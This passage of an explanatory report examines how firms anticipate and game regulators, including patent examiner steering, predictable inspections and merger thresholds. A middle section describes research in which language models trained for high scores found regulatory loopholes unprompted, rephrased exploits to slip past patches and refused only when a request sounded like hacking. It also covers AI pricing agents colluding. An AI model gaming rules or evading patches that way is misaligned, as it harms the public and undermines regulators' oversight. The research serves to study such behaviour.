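An applicant who learns early that a filing will probably fail can revise it or save money by dropping it. *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024) notes that each round of drafting and examination can cost thousands of dollars for a small business without in-house specialists. The agency also benefits because its staff spend less time on applications that are likely to fail. In tax, a client who learns that a scheme would probably lose in court may decide not to try it.

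Even steering can be innocent, as when an attorney rewords a claim because the office would otherwise mistake a real advance in computing for a way of doing business. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) warns that applications with thin technical descriptions and clumsy claims tend to end up in class 705, the old category for business methods. An applicant who avoids this by explaining the technology properly gives any examiner a better document to work from. Chien and colleagues found that software patents used about 10 more unique words than a comparison group before *Alice*, and about 20 more among patents filed after it. This is consistent with applicants adding detail, though a word count cannot show whether the detail was useful.

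The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) now helps applicants anticipate its examiners' objections. In a pilot programme that began in October 2025, an AI system searches for earlier publications and sends the applicant up to ten of them before examination starts. The USPTO describes this as earlier warning of possible problems. Applicants can respond by narrowing their claims, postponing examination or giving up. The programme had room for 3,200 applications, and the office waived the $450 fee in March 2026. By 16 April, however, it had received only 169 requests and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). One attorney who received the results complained that seven of the ten documents "missed the mark by miles".

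Cheap forecasts could also narrow the gap between large and small firms by giving small ones a rough version of the judgement that large ones buy from lawyers and former officials. But Chien and colleagues thought it plausible that the tools cost too much for the smallest applicants. The 2022 IPWatchdog article suggests a free public tool from the patent office that would show all applicants where their drafts were likely to go. This would remove the advantage of those who can pay, but it would also let every applicant steer their application.

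### A better application or a friendlier examiner

In *Automation and Predictive Analytics in Patent Prosecution*, law professor Ebrahim (2019) argues that AI will benefit patent applicants more than examiners because it widens an existing information gap between them. Applicants already know things that examiners don't, such as how the invention came about and what earlier drafts contained. AI adds detailed knowledge of how the patent office behaves, drawn from constantly updated patent data. Ebrahim adds that human examiners increasingly face automated drafting, automated replies to their objections, and "cloems", which are computer-generated variations on the wording of a claim.

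Ebrahim treats the relationship between applicants and the patent office as a "patenting market", which works more efficiently when both sides are well informed. He proposes that the office set up an AI unit to counteract the applicants' tools. The office has since moved partly in this direction. Its examiners have had an AI search tool since at least 2022, so the gap between the two sides may not have widened as much as Ebrahim feared. The tool helps examiners find earlier publications, but it doesn't show them when an attorney has tried six versions of a claim and filed the one most likely to reach a lenient colleague.

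Such steering raises the odds of a patent without making the application better. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) found that more experienced examiners cited fewer earlier publications, granted more patents and more often granted them without a rejection. In the patent simulation by Jang and colleagues, the most lenient type of simulated examiner reached a favourable decision 99.5% of the time and the strictest type 7%, on the same 100 cases. Real examiners probably differ less, because the researchers built those two types by combining several lenient or several strict traits. Most of the lenient type's favourable decisions were also invitations to amend.

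Some of the harm falls on other people. Barber and Diestre note that lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which are more likely to end in litigation and be struck down. Feng and Jaravel (2020), in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, found that patent assertion entities, firms that make money by enforcing patents they have bought, overwhelmingly buy patents that lenient examiners granted. Barber and Diestre also found that firms shopped for examiners mainly in fields where litigation was rare, so the threat of losing in court, which should discourage companies from collecting weak patents, is weakest where the practice is most common.

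Steering can also keep an application away from the people best able to judge it. *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* (Crouch, 2026) traces the practice to Alexander Graham Bell, who filed his telephone application in 1876 under the title "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later alleged that Bell had deliberately kept the application vague and that, as a result, the examiner never searched for earlier work on transmitting speech. Bell's patent survived the challenge. If the government was right, this was gaming, because the application met the formal requirements but avoided the search that examination is meant to provide.

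Mehrle's proposed reforms focus on the patent office and include clearer guidance for examiners, easier transfers between art units and fewer units overall. If similar applications had similar chances in every unit, attorneys would have little reason to buy the predictions. Banning the software would leave the differences between units in place, and attorneys could go back to relying on experience to steer applications.

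## Do AI systems find gaps in rules without being asked?

Patent attorneys who steer an application do so deliberately, and use software only to predict which wording is likely to work. But a firm that trains an AI system to raise its profits might game a rule without anyone deciding to. A regulation resembles the scoring rule that developers use in training, because both set measurable thresholds and exceptions and leave part of their purpose unstated. A system prone to reward hacking might therefore exploit either.

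The fullest test so far comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, and trained language models to score well in them. Although the instructions never mentioned loopholes, the main model came up with plans that matched 61% of the amendments that real institutions later made to close loopholes in the same rules. None of the plans reached a real agency or market.

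### Old rules without their amendments

SocioHack includes 32 historical rule systems, each based on real rules in which people found loopholes that an institution later closed. One example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on share sales that company insiders arrange in advance. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the rules as they stood before the amendments, which they kept as a hidden answer key. Some of the rules did not come from regulators, such as an airline's ticket conditions and the US basketball league's salary cap.

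Another 20 systems are synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote each one around one or two known kinds of weakness, such as a threshold that firms can stay just below, and people checked the results. The model worked from a hand-written example about a school system that can raise its graduation rate by persuading weak pupils to leave. The last 20 systems keep the scoring and loopholes of the synthetic ones but move them to invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, so that a model can't recognise a real institution.

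The model in training sees the rules, its role, the points on offer and a list of constraints. It doesn't see the answer key, the list of actions that the simulator recognises, or how each action affects the score. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions from the fixed list, works out their consequences and counts the points.
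3. Each plan receives a reward based on its points, or zero if it breaks a constraint.
4. The training adjusts the model towards the plans with above-average rewards.
5. Gemini writes a patch for each loophole that worked. The patch is a new constraint in plain language, and it goes into the next round's instructions.

The reward for a plan that respects the constraints is

$$R = \eta + q,$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and $q$ is the plan's rank among the round's valid plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting a new record therefore pays more than repeating an old success. Ten rounds produce 60 plans for each rule system.

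The instructions did not explicitly ask the model to find loopholes, but the set-up strongly encouraged it to. The model was told to aim for a high score, and each patch closed one profitable route and left it to find another.

### What training added

Liu and colleagues also tested three methods that involved no training, each with the same limit of 60 plans. In the first, they asked the model for all 60 plans in a single pass. In the second, they asked in rounds and added the growing list of patches to the instructions. The third method produced new plans by combining and altering the most successful ones. In the table, recall is the share of hidden amendments that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of plans that matched an amendment.

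| Method | Historical: recall | Historical: precision | Synthetic: recall | Fictional: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans in a single pass | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Breeding plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the historical rules, the trained model did best on both measures. But its recall was only 7.5 percentage points higher than that of the single pass, so the untrained model could probably have found most of the same things. A firm may be able to get plans like these without any training, by asking an ordinary model for 60 ways to score well and reading through the answers.

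On the other two sets, training tied with the best alternative, breeding plans, on the synthetic rules and scored 8.5 points below the best alternative, the single pass, on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues point out that each invented system's weakness is concentrated in one planted loophole, so further search gains little, whereas real rules have several weak points. This explains the tie better than the deficit.

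Training looks more effective in a side experiment. A model trained only on the historical rules outscored models trained directly on the invented ones by more than 15 points on both sets. Training on the historical rules seems to have taught it something general about where rules are weak. However, the figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates it.

The recall figures also count matched amendments rather than separate discoveries, and one plan can match many amendments. On average, the first successful plan in each historical system matched 44% of the amendments. In the airline case, a single paragraph of advice on buying cheap tickets matched nine of the ten hidden amendments. A plan that combines every trick a traveller might try will have high recall.

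The behaviour also appeared when Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other models from the Qwen and Gemma families, which recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments. All the trained models were small by 2026 standards. They were kept small because of cost, according to ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026), which relays a report in the journal *Science*, and Liu expects more powerful models to find more loopholes.

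### Refusals, penalties and patches

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but in this study that training did little to stop the model from exploiting loopholes. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues told it to "hack this system and find a loophole", but almost never when they asked it to score well under the same rules. It also refused much more often on the synthetic rules than on the fictional ones, although the loopholes were the same, so the refusals seem to depend on how a request sounds. When asked whether its successful plans were exploitative, the model flagged only 37% of them. It did well on plans that raised obvious legal or ethical issues and badly on those that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on two rules interacting.

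Heavier penalties also had little effect. The scoring deducts points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but recovered about as many amendments in the end. This is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems, because the reward depends on how a plan ranks. A larger deduction affects training only if it changes the order of the plans or stops one from setting a record, and a plan that avoids the bad outcome loses nothing. The experiment also did not reproduce the choice firms make when they weigh a fine against a profit in money.

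Lowering the randomness of the model's writing was the most effective change to the training itself, cutting recall from 70% to 57% on three high-stakes rule systems. Liu and colleagues did not test the simplest defence, which is to tell the model to respect the purpose of each rule.

In an extended run, training on five of the historical systems lasted 100 rounds instead of 10. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each, and many later plans kept the old mechanism but adopted the language of the patch meant to stop it. In four of the five systems the pass rate in the last round was zero, which suggests that by then the patches had blocked everything the model was trying. ThePrint, however, reports that in some scenarios the model was still finding new ways around the rules after more than 100 rounds of patching.

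### The drug-patent case

Of the historical systems, the US rules on approving cheaper copies of brand-name drugs come closest to showing an AI system anticipate changes in the law. The maker of a brand-name drug can sue a company that wants to sell a copy, and the lawsuit delays the FDA's approval of the copy for up to 30 months. Brand-name companies used to obtain several delays in a row by bringing more patents into the dispute, until Congress limited them in 2003 to one delay for each application to sell a copy.

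SocioHack used the law as it stood before that reform. The first patch from the training closed the same gap that Congress had closed. The next patches limited settlements in which a brand-name company pays a rival to stay off the market temporarily. The Supreme Court had exposed such deals to antitrust challenge in *FTC v. Actavis* in 2013. Later patches restricted the use of reworked versions of a drug to prolong its protection. As of 2026, Congress has considered bills on this but has not passed them.

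The order might match because the model searches for the highest-scoring plans, companies look for the most profitable loopholes, and legislators tend to act first on the abuses that cost the most. If this holds generally, a firm could train a model on the current rules and treat its most profitable plans as a rough list of what the government will ban next. The firm would then know which practices to exploit while they are still legal and which reforms to lobby against.

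One case can't establish this. Three stages would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and Liu and colleagues give a detailed timeline for only one of their 32 historical systems. They accept that the search follows rewards, not dates, and call the match a tendency. Another problem is that the trained model supplied only the exploits. Gemini turned them into proposed reforms, and its training data almost certainly covered the changes of 2003 and 2013 and may well have covered the pending bills. A convincing test would use rules that changed after both models' training data ended, and would require a probability that a given reform passes by a given date.

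### Memory, the simulator and the judge

Data leakage inflates forecasts of past interest-rate decisions, and it could inflate all the historical results here too. Liu and colleagues built the historical systems from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kind of text that language models train on. They asked the model directly about weaknesses in the rules but used the answers only to measure how often it refused, so nobody knows how many of the loopholes it could already have listed. In the fictional set, the untrained model found 61% of the planted loopholes without any real institution to recognise, so memory of particular laws can't be the whole explanation.

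The simulator may also have made loopholes the easiest way to score. Liu and colleagues had people check how Gemini translated 64 plans into actions. Gemini had recorded no action for 18 of them, because they described legitimate conduct that matched nothing on the list of actions. This suggests that the list consisted largely of exploits. If so, an honest plan had few ways to earn points, whereas a real business can usually make money by serving its customers. Training would then have steered the model away from honesty.

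Gemini also judged which plans matched which amendments. People who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with 93, a good result given that two people checking the same pair agreed only 83% of the time. A few of the errors are odd. For example, Gemini wrongly counted one plan as a match because it removed pre-ticked consent boxes, which is what the amendment required. The checkers also accepted about 90% of the simulator's translations.

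Liu and colleagues tested whether the model had merely learned the quirks of its simulator by showing it pairs of plans and asking which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and they take this as evidence that it had not learned those quirks. The evidence is suggestive at best, because reinforcement learning can train a model to do whatever earns points without making it able to explain what that is.

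Claims that the model found new loopholes need similar care. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues classed 12.8% of the trained model's historical plans as novel, meaning they matched no known amendment. Such a plan may exploit a gap that no regulator has noticed, or it may not work. Liu and colleagues describe the model's output as hypotheses that a legal expert would have to verify.

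### When people ask for loopholes

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether two models could find tax-avoidance strategies when asked outright. The test used 36 known US strategies, most of them from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In each case, the models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to propose a strategy. A tax expert judged whether each answer would work legally and make commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable strategy in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, since a thorough search found no earlier record of it. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

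Memorisation seems to have mattered less here than it may have in SocioHack. A model that had memorised the 36 strategies could have repeated them, but neither model gave a workable answer even a third of the time. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that the public sources leave out the details on purpose, because the IRS doesn't want to publish instructions.

Models were poor at recognising strategies that would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked newer models whether the result was at least arguable. Claude 4 accepted 20 of the broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and OpenAI's o3 accepted 12. An expert would have accepted none. A firm using such models could generate ideas cheaply, but it would still have to pay lawyers to find the few that work, and some charge more than $1,000 an hour.

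Another approach leaves most of the search to ordinary software. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) wrote a selection of tax and company laws as computer code. A search program then tried thousands of corporate structures and calculated the profit after tax for each. It rediscovered the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. A company placed its patents or other intellectual property in an Irish subsidiary managed from Bermuda, and licensed them through a Dutch company to the businesses that earned the money.

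If the law had no loopholes, structures that do the same business should earn about the same, but their profits fell into distinct levels. The most profitable group relied heavily on two provisions of Dutch tax law. A second program then identified what the profitable structures had in common, which was the core of the scheme. The language model only translated a user's plain-English descriptions into code, and it did not do this reliably. The researchers had also chosen laws that they knew to contain the scheme, which narrowed the search.

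Others have begun to look for gaps that are still open. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who say they used language models to find a "substantial number" of previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. They published only those they thought would cause no serious harm.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents set prices in a simulated market and told them to maximise profit. Two agents with long time horizons settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Liu and colleagues group the paper with these tax studies as examples of models finding loopholes under carefully designed prompts, but it did not involve legal texts, and it is closer to SocioHack because nobody had told the agents to collude. The result matters for regulators because competition law mainly targets agreements, and these agents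 never made one. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit and to 3% with five sellers. The agents also responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so it is a pity that SocioHack did not test an equivalent instruction.

The simulated insider trading in the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, by contrast, was evasion, not gaming.

### A loophole is not a forecast

Finding a gap in a rule is different from predicting how a regulator will respond to it. SocioHack has no officials whose response a model could predict. The constraints apply automatically, and every successful exploit leads to a patch in the next round. A real regulator might overlook an exploit for years, take the firm to court under the existing rule, or announce a new interpretation the following week. The researchers Schneier quotes believe that courts deal with most exploits by interpreting the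 rules, so a plan that fits the text of a rule may still lose in court.

In US tax law, much can depend on the regulator's response. A taxpayer who discloses a strategy may avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in the law, even if a court would reject it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues observe that many strategies meet this standard but would fail in court, and that taxpayers who use them hope to escape an audit. To decide whether to use one, a firm has to estimate the chances that the IRS will examine it, that the agency will challenge it, and that a judge will agree. In the expected-value calculation for anticipating a regulator, finding loopholes adds new options for the firm's conduct $a$, while forecasting supplies the probabilities $p(d \mid a)$. None of these studies combined the two, but a firm could do so with existing tools.

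A firm would have the least need to predict regulators if its exploit took effect before anyone could respond. Sadler and Sherburn call a gap that allows this a "legal zero-day", after the software flaws that attackers use before the developer knows about them. Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* that a legal zero-day must be a new discovery about the law that does serious damage at once and takes a long time to repair. SocioHack's historical loopholes cannot qualify because institutions had already found and closed them, but Sadler and Sherburn have built a separate test of whether leading models can find legal zero-days.

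## What happens to deterrence when firms can foresee inspections?

Regulators can't check every firm all the time, so they rely on deterrence. Even when breaking a rule would be profitable, firms comply because an inspector might come and a violation would then cost them money. A firm that can predict when inspectors will come needs to comply only at those times. A small model shows how much this weakens deterrence.

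### How often does a regulator have to inspect?

Suppose a firm gains $b$ by violating a rule for a period, such as a week, and pays a fine $F$ if an inspector comes. To keep things simple, the inspector never misses a violation, and the firm keeps its gain even when it pays the fine and cares only about money. If the chance of an inspection is $p$, violating earns $b - pF$ on average. The firm therefore complies when

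$$p \ge \frac{b}{F}.$$

If a firm gains 20 from a violation and the fine is 100, the regulator must inspect in more than 20% of periods to deter it. A regulator that inspects in 30% of periods is above that threshold, so the firm always complies.

Now suppose the firm has a forecaster that correctly predicts 80% of inspections and 80% of the periods without one. Over 100 periods, inspectors come in 30, and the forecaster flags 24 of those and misses six. In the other 70, it correctly forecasts no inspection 56 times and raises a false alarm 14 times. The firm therefore gets a "no inspection" forecast 62 times, and an inspector comes in six of those periods. The chance of an inspection after such a forecast is 6/62, or about 9.7%. That is well below 20%, so the firm violates.

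A firm that never broke the rule now breaks it 62% of the time. It gains 1,240 over the 100 periods and pays 600 in fines. Inspectors find a violation in only six of their 30 visits, so they might conclude that the firm complies 80% of the time, when it actually complies 38% of the time.

The general condition is easiest to write in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let $s$ be the forecaster's sensitivity, the share of inspections it flags, and $c$ its specificity, the share of quiet periods it clears. After a "no inspection" forecast, the odds of an inspection are $p(1-s)$ to $(1-p)c$. The firm complies only if these are at least $b/(F-b)$, which is the old threshold of $b/F$ turned into odds. Rearranging gives

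$$\frac{p}{1-p} \ge \frac{c}{1-s} \times \frac{b}{F-b}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the odds of an inspection must be even. The regulator has to inspect in 50% of periods, where 20% used to be enough. It could instead raise the fine. The table shows how much the inspection rate or the fine would have to rise for forecasters of different quality, assuming that a forecaster is equally good at flagging and clearing.

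| Forecaster's accuracy | Inspection rate needed if the fine is 100 | Fine needed if the inspection rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 20% | 67 |
| 60% | 27% | 90 |
| 80% | 50% | 207 |
| 90% | 69% | 440 |
| 95% | 83% | 907 |

If a regulator inspects 30% of the time, a forecaster that is right 60% of the time does no harm here, but the harm rises steeply as accuracy improves beyond that. The 80% figure is an assumption, because nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately AI can forecast inspections.

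A forecaster can't help a firm if the regulator chooses inspections truly at random and keeps the draw secret. Whatever data it uses, the forecaster will flag quiet periods at the same rate as inspections. Then $1-s$ equals $c$, the first fraction becomes 1, and the condition reduces to the original one. But few real schedules are that random. Inspectors keep office hours, group nearby visits to save travel, and go back to places that did badly last time.

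### When announcing the checks deters more

A forecast can also improve compliance. If the regulator in the example could inspect in only 15% of periods, a firm with no forecaster would always violate. A firm with the 80% forecaster would comply in the 29% of periods when it got a warning, because the chance of an inspection would then be about 41%. In this example, the forecaster increases compliance when the inspection rate is between about 6% and 20%, reduces it between 20% and 50%, and makes no difference below about 6% or above 50%.

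Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the same logic to ask whether police should tell drivers where they are. Suppose there are 100 miles of road, each patrol covers one mile, and the gain and fine are the same as before. With 30 hidden patrols, a driver who speeds faces a 30% chance of a fine on every mile, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. If the police announce the locations, drivers slow down for those 30 miles and speed on the other 70. With only ten patrols, the chance of a fine when they are hidden is 10% on each mile, which deters nobody, while announcing them makes drivers slow down for ten miles.

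The police should therefore announce where they patrol unless they have enough patrols to make speeding risky on the whole road. Lazear applies this argument mainly to exams. Students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test will cover, or they may not study at all, but students who learn easily will learn more if they are told less about it. Central banks face a related choice when they decide how much of a stress test to publish.

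The regulator can also announce part of its plan. Suppose again that it can inspect 15% of firms. It could pick 75% of firms at random, tell them they are in this year's group, and inspect one in five of them without revealing which. Every firm in the group would comply because it faces a 20% chance of inspection. If the regulator instead announced exactly which firms it would inspect, only those 15% would comply, and if it announced nothing, none would. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that concentrating enforcement in random bursts can be part of the strategy that minimises crime.

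Making inspectors visible involves a similar trade-off. According to *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket checks on public transport, uniformed inspectors should deter fare-dodging, but passengers can spot and avoid them. Plainclothes inspectors may catch more offenders but deter fewer people.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

The field evidence on predictable checks comes from organisations run by people, some of which could forecast the checks just by reading a calendar. In the United States, many air-quality monitors measure particle pollution only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a year at a time. The EPA allows monitors to skip days to save money. In 1993 it estimated that a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it measures every day.

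Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure air pollution on days when the monitors were off. Near 1,193 sites that measured every six days, pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly kept to the same calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA's network retired 490 of the six-day sites, the gap around them closed because pollution rose on what would have been monitored days.

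An average of 1.6% is small, but the effect appeared mainly when a county risked breaching the annual limit for fine-particle pollution. The gap was more than 7% after a month above that limit and close to zero after a month of clean air.

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges whole counties, not single factories, and a factory doesn't usually see last month's readings. Local governments do, and on monitored days they were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. But this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was also larger in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60% of capacity and could move production between days. That suggests firms took part, although Zou had no records of what any factory did on a given day. If they did, they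 were gaming the rule without breaking it, because the monitors recorded real air and running cleaner every sixth day is legal. Zou compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner during them.

Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The simple model would not predict this, because polluters can anticipate a three-day schedule as easily as a six-day one. The model leaves out the cost of switching between clean and dirty operation. Polluters may have found it worthwhile to cut back one day in six but too disruptive to do so one day in three.

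Some local agencies may have switched off their air monitors on days when they expected high pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether more than 1,300 monitors stopped working on days for which local governments had forecast bad air. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. Because these agencies ran the monitors and could forecast pollution, they did not need to predict what the regulator would do.

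### Restaurants with an hour's notice

Casinos, hotels and shopping malls in Las Vegas often contain several restaurants, and a health inspector may check a number of them in one visit. The first has no warning, but the others have time to hear that the inspector is in the building. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used this to measure the effect of brief advance notice. On average, the later inspections began 84 minutes after the inspector arrived.

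The study covered 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants from 2014 to early 2020 and compared each restaurant with itself. When a restaurant was inspected first, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and found 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. Lapses that a manager could correct with a quick reminder, such as staff not washing their hands, were 26% more common. Problems that nobody could fix in an hour, such as bad plumbing or pests, were only about 5% more common, a difference that could be due to chance. The result held when Makofske limited the later inspections to those in the first hour of an inspector's shift, to account for the possibility that tired inspectors miss things later in the day.

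These restaurants evaded the rules using very little information. Software that pooled sightings of inspectors across a city could give many more restaurants the same warning, although this is conjecture.

Predictable inspections also distort regulators' choice of which firms to inspect next. Many agencies inspect the worst performers more often. Makofske warns that if some firms can see inspections coming, this policy may target the firms that are worst at anticipating them rather than those that break the rules most. The same error would affect any software that ranks sites using past inspection results.

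The Las Vegas study could not show whether restaurants became more careless over time because they expected a warning. A change in Maricopa County, Arizona, made it possible to test for this effect. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, at a time arranged in advance. Most other food businesses still got surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared about 600 establishments that switched to video with more than 13,000 that didn't.

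Inspectors miss some things on video, so the study first looked at five rules that they check with a test in either format, such as a thermometer reading. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules, and the drop disappeared once inspectors returned in person. Across all the rules, video inspections found 41% fewer violations. On the first surprise visit after the video period, inspectors found 28% more violations than before it. Kitchen staff had apparently become less careful while they knew when inspections would come. This is stronger evidence of lost deterrence than the Las Vegas result, but hospitals and nursing homes were under exceptional strain in those years, and comparing them with ordinary restaurants can't fully account for that.

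Firms can learn what a particular inspector looks for, as well as when inspections happen. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had inspected it before. Part of the gap arose because new inspectors paid closer attention. The rest seems to come from restaurants concentrating on whatever their usual inspector cared about.

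More inspections give firms more to learn from. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on the illegal sale of hake that varied how often inspectors visited markets and whether their visits followed a pattern. Vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide the fish when visits were frequent and predictable as under any other combination. This weakens the case for raising the inspection rate, the simplest remedy in the model, because extra visits on a fixed pattern also help firms predict inspections.

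Advance notice can still be useful when firms break rules out of ignorance. In *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2020), critical violations became less common at restaurants that had received an announced inspection, but not at the others. A manager who knows the inspector is coming can be there to ask questions. This finding does not conflict with the Arizona result, because there the video calls replaced the surprise visits.

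### Mergers too small to report

When inspection depends on a size threshold, firms can forecast it almost perfectly with no effort. Since 1976, US companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and wait before completing it. Smaller mergers are just as illegal if they harm competition, but the agencies may never hear of them. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that small deals are exempt on the assumption that they are unlikely to raise serious competition concerns.

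In 2001 Congress raised the size above which firms had to report mergers from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that firms still had to report, and compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year.

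Before the change, the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year, so most of the extra mergers can't be ones the government would previously have stopped in court. Firms had apparently not been attempting them, as we would expect if they were deterred. This implies that a regulator's record of cases gives little idea of how much it prevents.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the threshold changed how many firms merged but fairly objects that the data can't show harm. The study treated two firms as competitors if they shared an industry code, and such codes are often far broader than a real market. Firms might also have merged more often just because the change spared them paperwork and uncertainty. Paperwork alone doesn't convincingly explain the increase, because it would have burdened other mergers too.

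Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* answers this question for one industry, US dialysis clinics. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far, so buying a single small clinic can create a local monopoly. About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, and firms had to report only around half of the purchases. The FTC forced firms to sell clinics in close to 90% of the reported purchases that would have concentrated a local market the most, but almost never did so when such purchases were unreported. After unreported purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and the share who went to hospital rose by four points from 64%.

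Firms may also adjust their deals to the reporting threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart conclude in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that firms can manipulate deals to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and that this harms competition. Firms can keep small deals quiet, too. Wollmann reports in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that after 2001, deals with an undisclosed price grew by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published one. Some law firms warn clients that an announcement may alert the authorities.

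Buying a small company is legal and may be harmless. Arranging a deal specifically to avoid notifying regulators is illegal, but the purpose can be hard to prove. In March 2026 two US senators wrote a letter asking whether Nvidia had arranged its deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, for this purpose. Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key staff, without buying the company. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that the companies apparently did not file a notification. The senators' letter raised a suspicion but did not show that Nvidia had arranged the deal to avoid filing.

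### Inspectors' discretion in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat complicates the case for replacing predictable inspections, which firms can easily get round, with random ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's publication of the same title. They doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random.

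Plants given extra inspections at random complied only slightly more than other plants. These inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but could visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of the regulator's choices. In the model's simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

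Random selection also leaves some people unchecked for years. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) discusses a federal recommendation that employers give each employee a 10% chance each year of a new background check. Under that rule, about 349 of 1,000 employees would not have had a new check after ten years, because $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.349.

The Gujarat result fits the inspection model once $p$ depends on what the firm does. A plant that foresees an inspection on Tuesday has a reason to be clean that day, but if it foresees that heavy pollution will bring an inspection, it has a reason to be clean all the time, and a better forecast strengthens that reason. Deterrence depends on the plant's chance of being inspected if it violates. In the earlier example, a regulator that can visit only 15% of plants deters nobody by choosing them at random. If it knows enough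 to visit 25% of the violators and correspondingly fewer of the other plants, violating no longer pays.

This works only if the regulator picks its targets using something a plant can't change without polluting less. Thick smoke over a neighbourhood probably qualifies, but a plant can tidy its paperwork and pollute as much as before. An AI system that learned what attracts inspectors could show a firm the cheapest way to avoid them, which might have little to do with pollution. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so a firm there might well have found a way to avoid inspections without polluting less.

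## Does publishing a regulator's methods invite gaming?

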